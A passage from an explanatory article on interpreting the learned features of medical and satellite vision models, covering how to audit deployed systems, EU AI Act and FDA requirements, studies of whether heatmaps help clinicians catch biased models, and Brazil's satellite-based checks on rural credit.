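The team then trained a dictionary on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which experts had outlined ten body parts. The dictionary recovered nine of the ten, with an average precision of 0.61 across all ten. Parts that covered fewer patches, such as small or rarely visible ones, were harder to recover, so a rare sign of disease probably would be too.

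This is good evidence that a dictionary can contain concepts that nobody labelled, but the team still used labels to find them. In a real search, nobody would know which of 16,384 features to look at. The Matryoshka dictionary for everyday scenes also left 70 per cent of the embeddings' variance unexplained, so it could have missed much of what the model had learned. A fin has a visible outline, unlike whatever reveals sex in a retina. The team presents the work as a test of the method and claims no new biological discovery.

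### What to do with an unnamed feature

When a feature predicts an outcome and nobody can name it, researchers can work through these five steps:

1. Check acquisition and site. Test whether the feature also predicts the hospital, scanner, date or image sharpness, and whether it still predicts the outcome among images that share these. If possible, image the same specimen on a second machine. One of the ten clusters that best explained the colorectal model's scores consisted of out-of-focus tissue, mostly from less aggressive tumours, and it was linked to low risk.
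2. Check stability on new data. Fix the feature's definition and the threshold for calling it present, then test both on patients from another hospital. Retrain the dictionary as well, to see whether the feature or a group like it returns. In the colorectal study, the blurred cluster's link to low risk was clear in the first group of patients but uncertain in the second.
3. Look for a physical correlate. Compare the feature with gene activity, cell counts, laboratory results or measurements on the ground. Choose cases that separate likely explanations, such as patients with the same depth of tumour but different amounts of the feature.
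4. Try to teach it. Give experts examples with and without the feature, let them practise with feedback, and test them on new images that include near misses. Then check whether their own scores still predict the outcome.
5. Decide whether the feature is a finding, a shortcut or unresolved.

Step 4 should not come first, because people can learn to recognise blur or a scanner's tint as easily as a sign of disease. A feature that fails this step may not be an artefact, since the retinal models predict sex correctly even though ophthalmologists can't see how.

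To count as a finding, a feature should predict the outcome both within and between hospitals, and experts should be able to score it, with their scores showing the same link to the outcome. The case is stronger if the feature also corresponds to something physical. A feature is a shortcut if its link to the outcome disappears when image acquisition and site are held constant, or if the link is real but isn't the kind of evidence the task calls for. What evidence is appropriate depends on the task. A patient's sex may be a legitimate input to a model of heart disease risk, but a model that is supposed to find pneumonia in the lungs should not need it.

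By these criteria, the examples come out as follows:

| Feature | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital markers in X-rays | Models do worse at other hospitals | Shortcut |
| Tumor-adipose feature | Pathologists in a second country could score it, and it predicted survival there | Finding, though prospective studies are still needed |
| Out-of-focus colorectal cluster | Visible blur, uncertain in the second group | Probably a shortcut |
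| Evidence of sex in retinal photographs | Repeated in several datasets, but no agreed description | Unresolved |
| Evidence of race in chest X-rays | Persists across hospitals and within one, but no source found | Unresolved |

A feature no one can explain may be safe to leave in a model if removing it hardly changes the predictions. If the predictions depend on it, developers should record it as an unexplained input rather than give it a familiar name. They can examine it again when they have images from another hospital or a new kind of measurement.

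## What can an audit of a deployed system establish?

Hospitals and agencies already use vision models whose features nobody has fully explained. An auditor can't certify that such a system is safe in general, but can test specific claims about it. The range of possible tests depends on what the developer provides:

- With outputs alone, the auditor can submit images and see the predictions.
- With embeddings, the auditor can also look for features and check what information the model has extracted.
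- With the weights, the auditor can change a feature inside the model and see what happens to the prediction.
- With the training data, the auditor can look for signals that happened to go with the labels, and make sure that no test image was also a training image.

### Four claims and the access they need

| Claim | Evidence that counts | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses sound evidence | Removing named features changes the output as expected, and removing matched random features does not | Embeddings, and the weights of the part that turns them into predictions |
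| It avoids a named shortcut | The output stays the same when only the shortcut changes | Outputs |
| It will work at a new site | Accuracy on a representative sample of that site's own cases | Outputs |
| Its users can catch its errors | Users' decisions on cases where the system is known to be wrong | Outputs, and the users |

The first claim takes the most access. With embeddings alone, an auditor could show that a prostate grader has information about cribriform glands, but not that the grade depends on it. If a product is built on a public foundation model, the auditor can compute the embeddings independently, but the developer may keep the classifier that uses them private. Even full access may give only a partial answer. For Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate grader, an auditor could report that pattern 4 grades rely heavily on the named features, but not what accounts for the half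 of those grades that remained after the features were removed.

An auditor can often test whether a system relies on a named shortcut without access to the model's internals. The best test changes only the shortcut, for example by scanning the same slides on two machines or covering a hospital's marker on an X-ray. If the predictions don't change, the system isn't relying on that signal in those images. It may still rely on other signals, such as the brightness of the scan.

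Testing a system at a new site requires enough patients, but no access to the model's internals. Suppose a developer promises that a system detects 95 per cent of cancers, and it detects 95 of the first 100 cancers at a new hospital. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, so the system could be missing about 11 per cent of cancers, more than twice the promised 5 per cent. The result also applies only to that hospital's current scanners, patients and software version. A map of the area of applicability can show that some inputs are unfamiliar, but it can't make up for testing on too few patients.

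To find out whether users will notice a system's mistakes, an auditor has to give them a mix of cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong, and record what they decide. The auditor can't learn this by examining the inside of the model.

### What a clean report on named features leaves out

Even if an auditor examines all 69 named features in the prostate grader and finds them sound, any of the 1,979 unnamed features could still respond to blur or a scanner's tint. Reviewing only the named features would not reveal this.

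An auditor who can't read all 1,979 might draw 300 at random and ask experts to look for faults. If they find none, some of the remaining features could still be faulty. To find out how many, suppose a share *p* of the features is faulty. The chance of drawing 300 sound ones is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

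The limit is about 1 per cent, or 20 faulty features among the 1,979. An exact calculation, which allows for the sample being a sizeable part of a fixed set, gives 18. Twenty features can matter, since removing one random set of that size made this grader assign noticeably more patches to the most severe pattern.

The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 70 per cent of them, the limit rises to about 28 features. A larger sample lowers the limit only slowly. To be 95 per cent sure that no feature was faulty, the auditor would have to read 1,881 of the 1,979 features, and the experts would have to make no mistakes.

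If the auditor also examines features chosen for their influence or their role in failures, the report should keep them separate from the random sample, because the limit can be calculated only from that sample.

Reading features one at a time can also miss a shortcut spread over many of them. Suppose 50 independent features are each more active on images from scanner B by a fifth of a standard deviation. Any one of them would identify the scanner with an AUROC of only 0.56, and its panel would look normal, but all 50 together would reach 0.84. An auditor can detect this by training a classifier to predict the scanner from all the features at once. A high score would show that the information is available to the model, and rescanning the same slides would then show whether it affects the predictions.

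An auditor who trains a sparse autoencoder on someone else's model sees only the part of each embedding that the autoencoder reconstructs. The model still uses the full embedding, including whatever the autoencoder left out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need outside certification, but those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the start date at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at 2 December 2027 for the separate uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the duties for medical devices were delayed by one year because the necessary standards and certification arrangements were not ready.

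Once the duties apply, developers will have to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the instructions for use must contain. They must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

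*Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The system must also be provided in a form that helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require any particular one.

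Neither article explicitly requires a developer to explain a model's internals, for example by naming its features or showing which ones a prediction depends on. A developer could argue that thorough test results, clear warnings and good training satisfy both articles. A regulator might disagree for a particular system, since "sufficiently transparent" is open to interpretation.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the system turned an image into a score. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally apply to a diagnostic imaging model that is high-risk because it is a medical device. AlgoSoc points out that people also lose this right if an operator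 successfully argues that its system falls under one of the exceptions to the high-risk category.

Two other provisions could limit the Act's effect on medical imaging. The Act covers a system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A diagnostic model sold before August 2028 and not significantly redesigned might therefore never have to comply, although systems intended for public authorities must do so by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit specific duties, including those on transparency and oversight, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

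Official bodies will be able to see more than the public. *On qualified transparency mandates for oversight bodies under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes their legal powers to obtain information about AI systems in confidence. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the national market regulator, which must ask the developer or user for it if necessary. Hospitals and outside researchers who want to examine a model's features will usually need to negotiate a contract for access.

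### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews AI medical devices, published draft guidance in January 2025 on what developers should submit and how they should manage a device after its release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

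The draft addresses the problem of opaque models directly. Users may find AI devices hard to understand, it warns, partly because the models rely on correlations "that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It recommends that developers:

- describe the device's inputs and outputs, and list the scanners or other equipment it works with
- explain how AI achieves the device's purpose and how clinicians will use the output
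- use representative data for development, testing and monitoring
- test performance in subgroups of the intended patients
- plan for data drift, in which inputs change over time and performance may fall without users noticing.

The FDA also asks for a technical description of the model and how the developer built it. That description could reveal the type of network and its training data, but it is not an account of what the network has learned. The recommendations are not binding and would not become binding in a final version, but the agency can ask for additional information about a particular device during a review.

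One part of US law does depend on explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an exemption for software that supports clinical decisions if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so developers of radiology and pathology models can't avoid FDA review by adding an explanation.

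The FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers changes that a developer plans in advance. Once the agency has authorised such a plan, the developer can make the changes without a new submission. If an update involves retraining, it can rearrange the model's features, so an audit that names them applies only to the version audited. The auditor should record that version and repeat the key tests after each update.

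### Explanation or testing?

The FDA's emphasis on testing fits one side of a dispute about clinical AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. When a heatmap marks a region, people tend to assume that the model used the same features there that they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous testing, including at outside hospitals, a more direct way to establish that a system is safe and effective, but they still think explanations can help find faults during development and audits.

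Trial results from one hospital are less informative about the next for an AI model than for a drug, because the images a model receives depend on local scanners, stains and procedures, while a tablet has the same contents everywhere. This weakens a comparison that people who favour testing sometimes make between AI and drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work.

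*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* argues that clinicians need explanations before they will trust a system with life-or-death decisions. It describes a model that recognises when a ventilator delivers air too slowly for a patient. The model had an accuracy of 0.902, but its developers warned that clinicians might struggle to interpret its decisions. The data came from only 28 patients, so testing the model on more patients would probably justify trust better than an explanation would. A persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

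A better argument for explanation is that a test can miss a shortcut that exists at every test site. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs partly by recognising chest tubes, and 80 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs already have a tube. The model detects all 80 but only 8 of the 20 untreated patients, so it misses 60 per cent of those who most need a diagnosis. Its overall detection rate is still 88 per cent, and that rate may be similar at other hospitals because they use tubes too.

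Scoring the patients without tubes separately would reveal this problem immediately. But the usual subgroups are based on age, sex and type of scanner, and nobody would think to check for tubes without some reason to suspect them. An explanation can supply that reason even if it isn't fully reliable, because the separate test can then confirm or refute the suspicion.

It is less certain how often explanations supply such leads in practice. Counterfactual images led dermatologists to the colour-balance problem in skin-lesion classifiers, but explanations did little to reveal the shortcuts that Adebayo and colleagues had planted.

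Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued for using models that people can follow directly when the stakes are high, which would avoid the problem. For images, the nearest equivalent is a concept bottleneck model, but such a model could not have used the tumor-adipose feature until somebody had named it.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge the likely causes. In some cases, the clinicians also saw predictions from an AI model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The team randomly chose which clinicians would also see heatmaps that explained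 the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did considerable harm, and the heatmaps undid little of it. The difference between the biased conditions with and without heatmaps was about 2 points and not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done worse than without AI. The clinicians judged written cases in an online survey, and they might be more careful, or more hurried, with real patients.

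Heatmaps may also make people quicker to accept advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice, explained either by marking the relevant part of the image or by comparing the image with typical examples of the condition. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with marked images and 85.3 per cent with comparisons. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was similarly low with both, at 23.6 per cent with marked images and 26.1 per cent with comparisons.

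Other studies mostly test whether explanations improve accuracy in general. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heatmaps as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmaps. The further gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant, even though any benefit from seeing the scans again would have added to it.

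In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. The study was only a survey, so it can't show whether the heatmaps improved decisions. Auditors who relied on user satisfaction could therefore approve an explanation that has no effect on accuracy, or one that makes people accept more errors.

Written explanations may work differently from heatmaps because a reader can check each step of an argument against the image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to one of three kinds of AI output: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with its reasoning. An auditor could use the same design to compare versions of a product before release. To measure whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, the auditor would also have to separately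 score the cases where the AI was wrong.

Another useful design is to give clinicians bad explanations on purpose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested clinicians on ten cases. For each case, they chose an insulin dose on their own, saw the AI's dose, and then saw an explanation that had been scrambled without their knowledge. In an imaging audit, researchers could swap the heatmaps of different patients. If clinicians accept the same predictions as confidently as they did with the correct heatmaps, they are not using the heatmaps to check the predictions.

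Such a test needs enough errors to be informative. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a reader of 40 ordinary cases will see about two errors. An auditor can add more, but users who notice that the system is often wrong may become more careful than they would be at work. It is better to hide a moderate number of errors among many ordinary cases, and to compare the results with how the same people perform without AI.

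### Satellite records and farm credit in Brazil

Vision models for satellite images undergo fewer such tests, although their errors can also cost people money. PRODES, the deforestation monitoring programme of Brazil's space research institute (INPE), is a well-documented example of a satellite record with direct consequences. INPE's analysts have traditionally mapped clearings by examining the images themselves, so PRODES is not an opaque model. But if a vision model drew the same outlines, farmers would face the same consequences and have the same ways to contest them.

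National Monetary Council rules (CMN, 2025) require banks to check whether native vegetation was cleared after 31 July 2019 before they grant certain kinds of rural credit, including loans at subsidised rates. The check was originally due to start in January 2026. According to AIBA's *Novas Regras do Crédito Rural com Base no PRODES/INPE* (2026), a notice from a farmers' association in Bahia, it began on 1 April for properties larger than four "fiscal modules", a unit of land whose size varies by municipality. The check will apply to smaller farms from 4 January 2027.

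The bank looks for overlaps between PRODES clearings and the property's boundaries in Brazil's rural land registry. Abiove, which represents the soy industry, says that a detection automatically counts as clearing. The bank must then ask for documents, so the burden of proof falls on the owner. AIBA warns that a flagged farm can lose access to subsidised credit and rural insurance. A bank may also move an existing loan to market interest rates or demand early repayment. Approval can be slow even after the owner submits the right documents.

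People disagree about how fair this is. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, considers it progress to withhold credit from properties with illegal deforestation. *Restrição de Operações de Crédito Rural por Incidência de indício de desmatamento* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026), a note from Brazil's farm confederation, describes the confederation's efforts to suspend or delay the rules. DATAGRO, a farm consultancy, counted 5.4 million detections on rural properties up to October 2025. A critic it quotes says many ordinary activities trigger detections, such as clearing pasture or replacing eucalyptus with coffee.

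People on both sides talk about "false positives", but the term covers different errors, which call for different evidence:

- If nobody cleared any native vegetation, the owner or the bank can submit a technical report. Images from before and after the supposed clearing, with dates and photographs from the site, would be the most useful evidence.
- If the clearing was real but legal, the images are correct. The owner needs a permit, or proof that an official process to put the land in order is under way.
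- If the clearing was on a neighbour's land, the fault may lie in the registered boundary. A land survey would help more than another satellite image.

Explaining the model's features would help an owner little in any of these cases, because the dispute is about what happened on the ground or who had permission. The owner mainly needs to know which outline and which image dates led to the flag. A tenant could be in a harder position, because the check applies to the farmed property, but Abiove mentions only the person responsible for the property and the bank as able to submit a technical report.

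Individual appeals also can't show how common an error is. Owners who can't afford a technical report may not appeal, and nobody has a reason to appeal when the system misses an illegal clearing. An auditor would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged land. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen detections were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent, with an interval from about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. Among 5.4 million detections, that would mean roughly 200,000 to 350,000 errors.

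Interpretability would be more useful to the agency for finding out why such errors happen. If a vision model made the maps, an auditor could collect known cases of eucalyptus harvesting, storm damage and illegal clearing, and test whether the model's embeddings distinguish them. Young and Keshav's features for wind and beetle damage looked the same as those for logging. If a deployed model had the same weakness, the agency could require a person to check those cases before a bank blocks anyone's credit.
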